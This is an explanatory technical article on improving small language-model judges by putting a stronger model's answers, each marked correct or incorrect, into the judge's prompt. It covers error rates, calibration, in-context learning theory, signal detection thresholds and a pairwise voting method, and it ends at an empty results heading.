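# Using a stronger model's labelled outputs as in-context examples for a weaker judge

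## What the method is and how the prompt is built

Language models now grade much of the text that other language models write. Researchers call the model that does the grading the judge, and the model that wrote the answer the generator. A small judge is cheap and can run on a local machine, but it usually makes more mistakes than a large one. One proposed remedy leaves the small model as it is and changes only what it reads. Before the answer it has to assess, its prompt contains answers that a larger model wrote to other questions, each with a mark of correct or incorrect. A complete prompt of this kind can be very short:

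```
Decide whether each proposed answer is correct.

Question: A cook buys 4 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 15 eggs.
How many eggs are left?
Proposed answer: 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 15 = 33. The answer is 33.
Verdict: correct

Question: A ticket costs $40. Students get 25% off.
What do 3 students pay together?
Proposed answer: 3 × 40 = 120. 25% of 40 is 10.
120 − 10 = 110. The answer is 110.
Verdict: incorrect

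Question: A tank holds 200 litres and leaks 8 litres an hour.
How much is left after 6 hours?
Proposed answer: 8 × 6 = 48. 200 − 48 = 162. The answer is 162.
Verdict:
```

The small judge continues the text after the last "Verdict:". It should write "incorrect", because 200 − 48 is 152. The egg and ticket blocks are labelled examples, each with a question, an answer and a mark (some studies use a score instead). The answer about the tank is the target answer. The judge's weights stay fixed, so any change the examples make to its verdict is in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour that comes only from examples in its prompt. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot, one with a handful is few-shot, and one with dozens to hundreds is many-shot.

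Unlike this method, training a judge on labelled solutions changes the judge's weights, usually with thousands of solutions. A reference answer differs from the in-context examples because it addresses the target's own question, here the one about the tank, so the judge can compare the target with it.

### From questions to a verdict

The method starts with questions that have checkable answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that many later studies use. Each problem takes two to eight steps and has a known final answer. Multiple-choice exams and programming tasks with tests also work. The example questions should come from a different part of the dataset than the target questions, or the judge may see the solution to a question it later has to assess.

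Next, the stronger model answers the questions. The prompt needs wrong answers as well as right ones, but a strong model gets few easy questions wrong. At 95% accuracy, only one answer in twenty is wrong. Using harder questions produces more wrong answers, as does sampling many answers to each question with some randomness. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 per problem. Liu, Kou and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method for exam questions in *Enabling Weak LLMs to Judge Response Reliability via Meta Ranking*. They had the generator answer the five practice questions that come with each subject and kept every answer, which leaves the mix of correct and incorrect marks to chance.

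The label usually comes from comparing the final answer with the answer key. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) did this for mathematics and ran test cases for code. This takes little work, but it lets some bad solutions through. Had the larger model written "4 × 12 = 46, 46 − 13 = 33" about the eggs, its solution would still have been labelled correct, and Cobbe and colleagues warn of such cases. A few of them may not matter much among thousands of training solutions, but in a prompt with two examples, one is half of what the judge sees. Human experts can also read the reasoning, but this takes much longer. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it took 200 person-hours to label the feedback that five models gave on 366 faulty student programs.

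Someone then has to choose the examples and their order, and both choices can affect the results. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied a judge that grades answers about short videos. They drew five separate sets of examples, kept the order within each set fixed, and controlled how many of the four verdicts in a set were Yes. These controls matter because earlier work summarised in the paper found that models lean towards the most common label among their examples and that order alone can shift accuracy by up to 30 points. In the paper's single-example runs, the measured accuracy of the video system ranged from 53% to 71% depending on the example used. Some of that spread may come from the generator, which also saw the examples, but a result from one draw of examples is still weak evidence.

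The last step is the verdict. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, uses two versions of the prompt: one allows ten tokens for a single-wordverdict, and the other allows 8,192 tokens so that the judge can reason step by step first. *Mind the Gap* (2024) has a similar pair, with a justification of at most 50 words in the longer version. On the tank question, a one-word verdict leaves the judge no room to write out the subtraction. Researchers can also use the model's probabilities instead of a written verdict. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" and took the probability of "(A)" as the model's estimate of how likely the answer was to be right.

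Many published judge prompts contain one more line, the true answer to the target question. The few-shot prompt in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) sets every model answer beside the ground truth and marks it correct, incorrect or refuse. Ahmad and colleagues also gave their judge the true answer, and the one-word prompt in *SLMJury* includes it too. A judge given the true answer checks whether two answers match, so its results are only indirect evidence about a judge that must find the error in 200 − 48 = 162 without being given the true answer.

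### Who fills the four roles

Every such experiment has four roles: the writer of the examples, the labeller of the examples, the model that judges, and the model that wrote the target answers. Studies often use one model for several of these roles, which changes what the results mean.

Liu and colleagues used a setup similar to the one in the arithmetic prompt. One generator wrote both the examples and the target answers, the labels came from the answer key, and another model judged. Their main method compares the target answer with one labelled answer at a time, but they also tested ordinary few-shot prompts. One of their judges, Phi-2, has 2.7 billion parameters, while the generators had six or seven billion. Phi-2 was not necessarily the weaker model, because "weaker" and "stronger" refer here to how accurately a model solves the task itself, and a small model can outscore a larger one.

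*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) also puts an already graded answer into the judge's prompt, but the grade comes from the judge itself. In the main comparison, GPT-5.4 scored one answer from a public benchmark, then scored others with that graded answer in its prompt.

| Role | Arithmetic prompt | Liu and colleagues | Lail and Markham |
|---|---|---|---|
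| Wrote the examples | larger model | a chat model of 6 or 7 billion parameters | models behind a benchmark |
| Labelled them | answer key | answer key | GPT-5.4 |
| Judges | smaller model | Phi-2 and several others | GPT-5.4 |
| Wrote the target answers | any model | the model that wrote the examples | models behind the same benchmark |

The choice of labeller determines whether the marks contain knowledge that the judge lacks. Marks from an answer key do, but the judge's own scores can at most help it keep to a consistent scale. If the same model wrote the examples and the target, the examples may also reveal habits and typical mistakes that recur in the target.

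The target writer can also be a model more capable than the judge. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to help a weaker overseer supervise such a model, but a trustworthy labeller is hard to find in that case. In weak-to-strong generalization, labels pass in the opposite direction, from a weaker supervisor to a stronger model, which learns from them and ends up doing better than the supervisor.

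### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose a judge assesses 100 target answers, of which 80 are correct.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Incorrect answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 76 out of 80, or 95%. The true negative rate is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 67.5%. Plain accuracy is 84%, but a judge that accepted every answer would reach 80% on that measure and only 50% on balanced accuracy.

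Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a real case in which the choice of measure changes the winner. On 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule, one judge had a plain accuracy of 90% and another 85%. The one with 85% had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%, because it caught more of the violations. They also work out what a judge's errors do to comparisons between generators. If a share x of a generator's answers is correct, the judge will accept a share of

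TPR · x + (1 − TNR) · (1 − x),

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. A real difference between two generators therefore shrinks by the factor TPR + TNR − 1. For the judge in the table that factor is 0.35, so a generator that is 20 points better looks only 7 points better.

Lopsided error rates like these are common. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge programming feedback without labelled examples. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, while its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, would be about 60%.

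These numbers can change because the judge's acceptance threshold changes or because its discrimination does. The acceptance threshold is how good an answer must seem before the judge calls it correct. Discrimination is how well the judge's impression separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the judge accept more answers of both kinds, which raises the true positive rate and lowers the true negative rate. Better discrimination can raise one rate without lowering the other. Balanced accuracy does not fully distinguish the two changes. If the judge in the table became stricter and accepted 64 of the correct answers and 6 of the incorrect ones, its balanced accuracy would rise to 75%, though it might be no better at checking the arithmetic. The AUROC avoids this problem. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct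 answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found what looks like a shift in the judges' threshold for accepting answers. Ten models, given the correct answer in the prompt, judged 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines. Prompts with examples and detailed instructions barely changed accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but the share of errors that were wrongful acceptances fell by 28.9 percentage points. The examples and the longer instructions were added together, so it is unclear which made the judges stricter.

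### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Papers on judges use the word "calibrate" for two different goals, and a method can reach one and miss the other.

Acceptance-rate calibration means that the judge accepts about as many answers as are correct. The judge in the table accepts 88 when 80 are correct, so it is 8 points too lenient. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) measures the same difference and calls it overconfidence. Calibration is a modest goal, because wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections can cancel out. With one balanced set of examples, Ahmad and colleagues' judge accepted 55.5% of 200 answers and the human consensus accepted 56.5%, but the judge and the humans disagreed on 82 answers.

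*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) defines probability calibration as a match between the judge's stated confidence and the outcomes, so that among all the cases to which the judge gives probability p, a share p turn out true. Kadavath and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into ten groups of equal size, compared the stated probability in each group with how often the predictions came true, and averaged the gaps. They also used the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower Brier scores are better, and a judge that always says 50% scores 0.25.

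Suppose a judge gives each of the 100 answers an 80% chance of being correct, and 80 of them are. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but it can't discriminate between correct and incorrect answers. If it accepts every answer it rates above 50%, it accepts all 100, so its acceptance rate is 20 points too high. A similar error occurs with real scores. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) adjusted judges' scores until they predicted workers' average ratings, but the share of responses that met the acceptance threshold was still wrong by a median of 10.7 points, because predicted averages cluster together and too few reach a high threshold. Adjusting the acceptance probabilities directly cut the pooled error to 0.1 points or less.

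Some papers use "calibration" even more loosely, to mean putting examples in the prompt. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) uses "few-shot calibration" to mean including five annotated examples per criterion. It measures success by agreement with reference verdicts, which rose for three of four small judges on just 44 cases. Lail and Markham call their single scored answer "calibration context". An example from an unrelated category helped as much as one from the same category, so they think it steadied the scoring scale and taught the judge little about the task.

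Kadavath and colleagues give the clearest reason to treat calibration and discrimination separately. When they gave a model more labelled examples in the prompt, the calibration of its judgements improved, while its AUROC changed much less. The evidence is indirect because the model was judging its own answers, but examples may mostly correct the probabilities a judge reports and do little to help it tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

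### Where the method comes from

Showing a model solutions marked right or wrong goes back to Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained their judge rather than prompting it. They fine-tuned a generator on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as using a generator 30 times the size. Verifiers much smaller than the generator still helped, and the researchers suspected that these small verifiers relied on fairly coarse cues in a particular generator's solutions more than on a thorough check. V-STaR later continued this work on trained verifiers.

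Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that a large model could give such verdicts from a prompt alone, with 20 examples. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) then made prompted judges popular. These judges were typically the largest models available (*From Calculation to Adjudication*, 2024), so researchers seldom asked how to help a weak one. Graded examples also entered judge prompts in 2023. A survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues, *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), traces them to two studies from that year that showed judges human assessments, and to a method called ALLURE, which kept adding cases where the judge had gone badly wrong. Many-shot versions followed. In the two 2023 studies, people supplied the grades, and the aim was to pass on a human standard of quality. Liu and colleagues (2024) focused on weak judges and took their grades from an answer key.

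## Theory: what labelled examples can and cannot change in a judge

A weaker judge can use the knowledge in a stronger model's labels only through in-context learning, and researchers still disagree about how that works. Most of their experiments use simpler tasks than judging, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. None of the experiments tested a weaker judge with a stronger model's labelled outputs, so the evidence is all indirect.

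### Inferring the task from the examples

A document usually keeps to one subject and one style, so a model that predicts its words well has to infer what kind of document it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model makes the same kind of inference from a few-shot prompt, and they call the hidden property it infers a "concept". In one of their prompts, lines giving the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi come before the words "Marie Curie was". Biographies often go from a name to a nationality, so GPT-3 continues with "Polish". The examples indicate that Curie's nationality should come next, but they contain no information about her, so GPT-3 must have learned in training that she was Polish.

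In mathematical terms, the prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

For a judge, the output is a verdict and the concept is a task, such as checking arithmetic. With only a few possible tasks, the integral becomes a sum with one term per task.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a small judge facing the tank question gives equal weight to two possible tasks, checking the arithmetic and checking whether the answer looks well laid out. If the task is arithmetic, it calls 200 − 48 = 162 incorrect with probability 0.7, because it usually gets subtraction right. If the task is layout, it calls the answer incorrect with probability 0.1. Without examples, the judge therefore calls the answer incorrect with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

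Suppose the prompt now includes the ticket example, a neatly laid out answer marked "incorrect", and the judge would have given that mark with the same probabilities, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.1 for layout. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the arithmetic task rises to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875, and the probability of rejecting the tank answer rises to 0.875 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.625. More examples of this kind push the weight towards 1 and the probability towards 0.7, but no higher, because this judge spots the wrong subtraction only 70% of the time.

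Xie and colleagues prove a general version, in which the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one scales like exp(n · r). Here n is the number of examples and r is the average log ratio, per example, between the probabilities that the wrong and the right concept give to the prompt. If r is negative for every wrong concept, the right one comes to dominate as examples accumulate. This requires the concepts to differ by enough to outweigh the oddity of the prompt, since ordinary documents rarely string unrelated examples together. Both the text of the examples and their labels count as evidence. Even when the concepts are hard to tell apart, the expected error falls as the examples get longer.

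The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly and that the right concept is one of those it learned. A weak judge doesn't meet the first assumption. It may infer from the examples that it should check the arithmetic, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to check better than it could before.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reject the Bayesian account. If a Bayesian learner draws further data from its current beliefs and updates on them, the average of its later predictions must equal its present one, a condition called the martingale property. Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this condition, and that their uncertainty doesn't shrink with more data as Bayes' rule requires. The average over tasks is therefore a rough guide to what examples can do, and isn't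 reliable enough to calculate how far a real judge will shift.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

In the tank calculation, the judge could already do both tasks and only had to pick one. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition. Task learning means picking up a new rule from the way the examples pair inputs with labels. For a model that only recognises tasks, the pairing makes no difference:

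p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

Here x is the new input, y is its label and k is the number of examples. Such a judge would infer from the arithmetic prompt that it has to mark answers as correct or incorrect, but swapping the marks on the egg and ticket answers would change nothing.

Pan and colleagues separated the two abilities on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They isolated recognition by labelling the examples at random. To isolate learning, they replaced the meaningful labels with numbers and gave no instruction, so the models could work out what "0" or "1" meant only from how the examples were labelled. With eight randomly labelled examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing, but larger models and more examples added little. With numbers as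 labels, large models improved a lot as the number of examples grew, while small models hardly improved. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their results with ordinary labels.

This is discouraging for a small judge. Its instruction already names the task and the two possible verdicts, so examples can add little by helping it recognise the task. They could still teach it new rules, for instance that the answer key treats a missing unit as an error, or that the generator often takes a group discount off only one ticket. But small models learned new rules poorly. Larger models and more examples also improved learning less on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) than on sentiment tasks, and checking a solution is probably closer to inference.

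The boundary between recognition and learning is blurry. Pan and colleagues concede that a model may "learn" a rule by matching it to a pattern from its training, which would be an advanced kind of recognition. However, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), a later paper, traces the two abilities to different attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of its prompt. The recognition heads attend more to the examples' labels, while the learning heads attend more to the new input.

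### Whether the labels matter

A judge that uses its examples only to recognise the task would do as well with random labels as with true ones, and in 2022 most models seemed to behave that way. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two prompting methods, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. Replacing true labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, on average 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Scores fell further when the example texts came from an unrelated source (3 to 16 points in most set-ups) or when random English words replaced the labels (5 to 16 points with the standard prompting method). Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

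Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that these averages hid large differences. Across 17 datasets, each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by up to 0.31 points on average, or about 31 points if every label is wrong. On one hate speech dataset, each percentage point lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points. Where labels made almost no difference, the models could barely do the task. A weak judge that seems robust to wrong labels may therefore be learning nothing from correct ones either.

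Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, objected to measuring accuracy alone. They also measured the probability that LLaMA and Falcon models gave to the right label. When true labels helped a model do better than guessing, replacing them with random labels almost always lowered this probability, even when accuracy barely changed. The drop was larger with more examples and in larger models, whereas Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 examples and only one model above 20 billion parameters. Kossen and colleagues also asked models which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. All but one of the models did better than guessing, although the answer could not have been in their training data.

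Later, stronger evidence shows that labels matter, at least to models that can do the task, but it is less clear what they change. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) divides the gain from examples into three parts: keeping to the allowed labels, writing them in the right format, and choosing better among them. The first two account for most of the gain, and the third is the least stable. A judge instructed to answer "correct" or "incorrect" may already get most of the benefit of the first two from that instruction.

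### Marks that contradict the judge

A label is most informative when the judge would have given the opposite one. Experiments with flipped labels test an extreme version of this, in which every positive review among the examples is labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class and scored them on the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would fall below 50%. The accuracy of small models barely changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a large model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, but the largest original GPT-3 model dropped only to about the level of guessing. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, made models less likely to follow flipped labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned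 versions did not drop below guessing.

This suggests that examples change a weak judge least where it most needs correcting. If it would accept the ticket answer, marking that answer "incorrect" may not change how it treats similar answers. But the experiments contradict the model more than this method does, because a reasonable judge already agrees with most true marks. Kossen and colleagues also dispute that small models ignore flipped labels. Their models, which had at least 7 billion parameters, learned to predict flipped labels better than chance, though with less certainty than ordinary labels, and more examples didn't close the gap. They also found that examples near the end of the prompt had more influence, so the effect of a contradictory mark may depend on its position.

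All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer small models respond more to the labels in their examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 92.5% accuracy on film reviews with eight correctly labelled examples, but 47.4%, about the level of guessing, with eight flipped labels. Across eight datasets, the averages were 79.3% and 52.8%. These accuracies show that the flipped examples influenced the model, though it did not fully adopt their rule. The paper concludes that small models cannot override the meaning of labels, and reports an "override rate" of zero. However, that rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true and the flipped label, which is impossible.

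*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) gives further reason to doubt that small models are stuck with their prior beliefs. When the experiment counted flipped labels as correct, even models with just over a billion parameters improved with the examples. Today's small judges can therefore probably learn from labels that contradict their own judgments, so mislabelled examples can also do them more harm. Experiments on judges' own prior beliefs test this more directly.

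### How far a better threshold can go

Suppose the marks do affect the judge. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human perception, separates a moved threshold from better discrimination. It treats each answer as producing a single score for how right it seems, and the judge accepts every answer whose score is above its threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas. With acceptance of a correct answer as the hit, they become:

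d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

c = −½ · [z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. The sensitivity d′, which measures discrimination, is the distance between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, in units of the scores' spread. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative c means the judge is lenient.

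The judge in the earlier table of 100 answers has a d′ of 1.39 and a c of −0.95. Its stricter version has a d′ of 1.37 and a c of −0.16, so the gain in balanced accuracy came entirely from the threshold.

Another example, also with invented numbers, shows the limit of such a change. Incorrect answers get scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and correct answers get scores from N(1,1). The judge starts with a lenient threshold of −0.5. A stronger generator's correct answers also get scores from N(1,1), but its mistakes are more convincing and get scores from N(0.6,1).

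| Incorrect answers | Threshold | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | −0.5 (lenient) | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| N(0,1) | 0.5 (best) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| N(0.6,1) | −0.5 (lenient) | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| N(0.6,1) | 0.8 (best) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The best threshold lies halfway between the two means and gives a balanced accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Examples that only move the threshold can raise this judge's balanced accuracy from 0.62 to at most 0.69, however many the prompt contains. To reach 0.80 at the best threshold, the judge would need a d′ of about 1.7. Against the stronger generator, where d′ is 0.4, the best threshold gives only 0.58. Adjusting the threshold for that generator hardly matters, because the old best value of 0.5 would also give about 0.58. Experiments are needed to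 measure how much more convincing a stronger model's mistakes are.

A lenient threshold is sometimes the right one. If 80% of the target answers are correct and plain accuracy is the goal, the best threshold in the easier case is about −0.9, which is even more lenient than −0.5. A judge could reasonably base its threshold on the share of examples marked correct, provided the same share of target answers is correct. Models do something like this whether or not the shares match. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) found that they lean towards labels that appear often or near the end of the prompt.

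Real scores may not fit two bell curves of equal width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the model with unequal spreads, where the simple d′ can change even if only the threshold moves. The AUROC doesn't assume any shape for the curves, so it is the safer measure when a judge reports probabilities. In the illustration, it is 0.76 for the ordinary generator and 0.61 for the stronger one, whatever the threshold.

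### Threshold shifts in real models

A medical experiment is the clearest real case of examples moving a threshold. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (November 2026), Zhan, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, whether cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. Some prompts also contained the notes and outcomes of five other patients.

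| | Note alone | With five similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.1% | 82.8% |
| AUROC | 0.858 | 0.818 |
| Patients predicted to die | 36% | 18% |

Only 16% of the patients died. The examples made the model predict death less often, which raised its accuracy even though it became worse at ranking patients by risk. Using randomly chosen patients as examples gave almost the same accuracy, 82.7%. Both kinds of example were less accurate than predicting survival for everyone, which would have given 83.6%. Zhan and colleagues then used labelled patients to fit a threshold for each type of cancer and applied it to the prompt without examples, which raised accuracy to 86.5%.

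Shuffling the outcomes among the five similar patients made no detectable difference, as pure task recognition would predict. However, this test was weak because in 48% of cases all five patients had the same outcome, so shuffling changed nothing. Long hospital notes may also have distracted the model in a way that short arithmetic solutions would not.

The direction in which examples shift a judge's labels is hard to predict. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026), models were tested on recognising a type of verb phrase after seeing one example per class. Llama 3.1 8B identified too many phrases as that type, while Qwen 2.5 identified too few.

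Other material in a prompt can move the threshold too. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) had three models check mathematics solutions after an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this reduced wrongful rejections by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The threshold moved every time, and no gain in d′ survived statistical correction, although the test for d′ was only half as sensitive as the test for the threshold. The model had produced the earlier verdicts itself, so they could not have added knowledge from an answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that judges became stricter when answers came with longer accounts of how the writer had checked them. In the most affected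 of five judges, wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while the five judges overall still caught almost every planted error.

### What better discrimination would look like

Labels can improve discrimination in some conditions. When Dong and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activations, its criterion changed but its sensitivity did not change significantly. Training on correct labels, which changed the weights, shifted the criterion and also raised sensitivity. Kossen and colleagues' experiment with private messages showed that examples in a prompt can also teach a distinction.

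A judge may also have room to improve because it doesn't use all the information it already has. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found this gap in open models that were asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple word counts and classifiers that read the models' internal states both separated the texts well, but the models' own answers were often near chance or ranked the texts the wrong way round. Similarly, the judge in the tank calculation could subtract, but without examples it gave half its weight to layout. Examples could therefore do more than move a threshold if they get a judge to use a better cue that it can already detect, but a judge that can't follow the solution has no such cue.

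A higher AUROC or d′ on target answers that played no part in choosing the examples would be evidence of better discrimination. With one-word verdicts, at least one of the two rates should rise without the other falling. Balanced accuracy alone can rank two improvements wrongly. If the judge in the illustration raised its d′ from 1 to 1.5 but kept its lenient threshold, it would score 0.64, less than the 0.69 it would get from a better threshold alone.

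The fairest comparison uses the same labelled answers to set the zero-shot judge's threshold, as Zhan and colleagues did. If the judge still does better with examples in its prompt, the examples have done more than correct its leniency. Shuffling the marks among the examples then shows whether the judge used which mark went with which answer, provided each set of examples contains both kinds of mark.

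Even a real gain in d′ may not carry over to other answers. When Laubrock trained a model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, it got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages but tended to rank human chat messages as more AI-like than AI ones, because features typical of AI writing in news can be typical of people in chats. A judge could similarly learn that one generator's wrong answers tend to be short, which would help it judge that generator's answers but mislead it about another's. To find out whether a judge has become better at checking solutions, researchers need to test it on target answers from a generator that wrote none of the examples.

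## Experiments that compare each answer with labelled answers one at a time

A judge that does poorly with a prompt full of labelled examples may still be able to compare two answers. Meta Ranking, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, relies on this. The judge compares the target question and answer with each labelled question and answer in turn, and either picks the more correct pair or calls the two equally valid. Simple code then turns the comparisons into votes for or against the target.

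The evidence is close to direct, but Phi-2, the main judge, is not necessarily weaker than the generators at the exam questions, although it is smaller. The marks also never appear in its prompt, so Phi-2 can't learn from them in context. The code uses them only when it adds up the votes.

### Counting the votes

Take the tank answer from the arithmetic prompt, 200 − 48 = 162. The judge should find it worse than the egg answer, which is correct, and equal to the ticket answer, which is also wrong. Each comparison becomes a vote:

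sᵢ = Sᵢ · δ(Sᵢ · rᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the mark of labelled answer i, +1 for correct and −1 for incorrect. The comparison result rᵢ is +1 if the target is better than that answer, 0 if the two are equal and −1 if the target is worse. The weight δ depends on the product Sᵢrᵢ. For English exam questions, Liu and colleagues set δ(+1) = 1, δ(0) = 1 and δ(−1) = −0.5. The target passes if the votes add up to zero or more.

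| Labelled answer | Target better | Equal | Target worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect | +0.5 | −1 | −1 |

A target answer that beats a correct answer is probably correct too, so it gets +1. Beating an incorrect answer gives only +0.5, because the target could be the better of two wrong answers. Losing to an incorrect answer gives −1, and losing to a correct one gives −0.5, because the target could be the weaker of two correct answers. A tie gives +1 if the labelled answer is correct and −1 if it is incorrect. The tank answer gets −0.5 and −1, so the method rejects it.

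With five labelled answers, as in the experiments, a vote might go like this:

| Labelled answer | Mark | Comparison | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | target worse | −0.5 |
| 2 | correct | equal | +1 |
| 3 | incorrect | target better | +0.5 |
| 4 | incorrect | target better | +0.5 |
| 5 | incorrect | equal | −1 |

The total is +0.5, so the target passes. If the judge had rated the fourth pair as equal, the total would be −1 and the target would fail.

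A judge that always compared correctly would always reach the right verdict. A correct target would tie with correct answers and beat incorrect ones, so it would get only positive votes, and a wrong target would get only negative ones. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that the comparisons reveal which answer is more reliable. A weak judge may not satisfy that assumption. The prompt's criteria include relevance, completeness and clarity as well as accuracy, so a neat wrong answer could beat a terse correct one.

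### What the marks contribute

Rearranging the formula separates the effect of the marks from that of the comparisons. With the English weights, a vote is

sᵢ = 0.75 · rᵢ + 0.25 · Sᵢ if the judge prefers one of the two answers, and

sᵢ = Sᵢ if it calls them equal.

When there are no ties, the total is therefore 0.75 × (target's wins − target's losses) + 0.25 × (correct labelled answers − incorrect labelled answers). It depends on how many labelled answers the target beats, but not on which ones. Suppose three of the five are correct. A target that beats all three correct answers and loses to both incorrect ones gets 3 − 2 = 1. A target that beats both incorrect answers and one correct answer, but loses to the other two, gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The totals are the same, although the first pattern suggests that the judge is confused and the second is quite reasonable.

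Without ties, then, the marks only determine how many of the five comparisons the target has to win:

| Correct answers among the five | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins needed to pass | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

This is a fairly stable acceptance threshold. Any ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones has to come from the comparisons themselves, except when there is a tie, which counts for the target if the labelled answer is correct and against it if the labelled answer is incorrect.

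Ties can also make the method look more capable than it is. A judge that called every pair equal would give every target the majority mark among the five labelled answers. Each exam subject in the experiments has its own five, so if the generator got four of the five algebra examples wrong, this judge would reject every algebra answer. Those rejections would often be right, because the generator probably does badly at algebra, even though the judge hadn't distinguished between any of the answers. Swapping whole sets of marks between subjects would show how much of the method's success comes from the marks indicating how hard each subject is for the generator.

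For translations, where the labels are quality scores, Liu and colleagues used the weights 1, 0 and −1. These weights cancel the sign of a mark, so the vote becomes |Sᵢ| · rᵢ. If every mark were +1 or −1, a target would pass whenever it won at least as many comparisons as it lost.

### Results on exam questions

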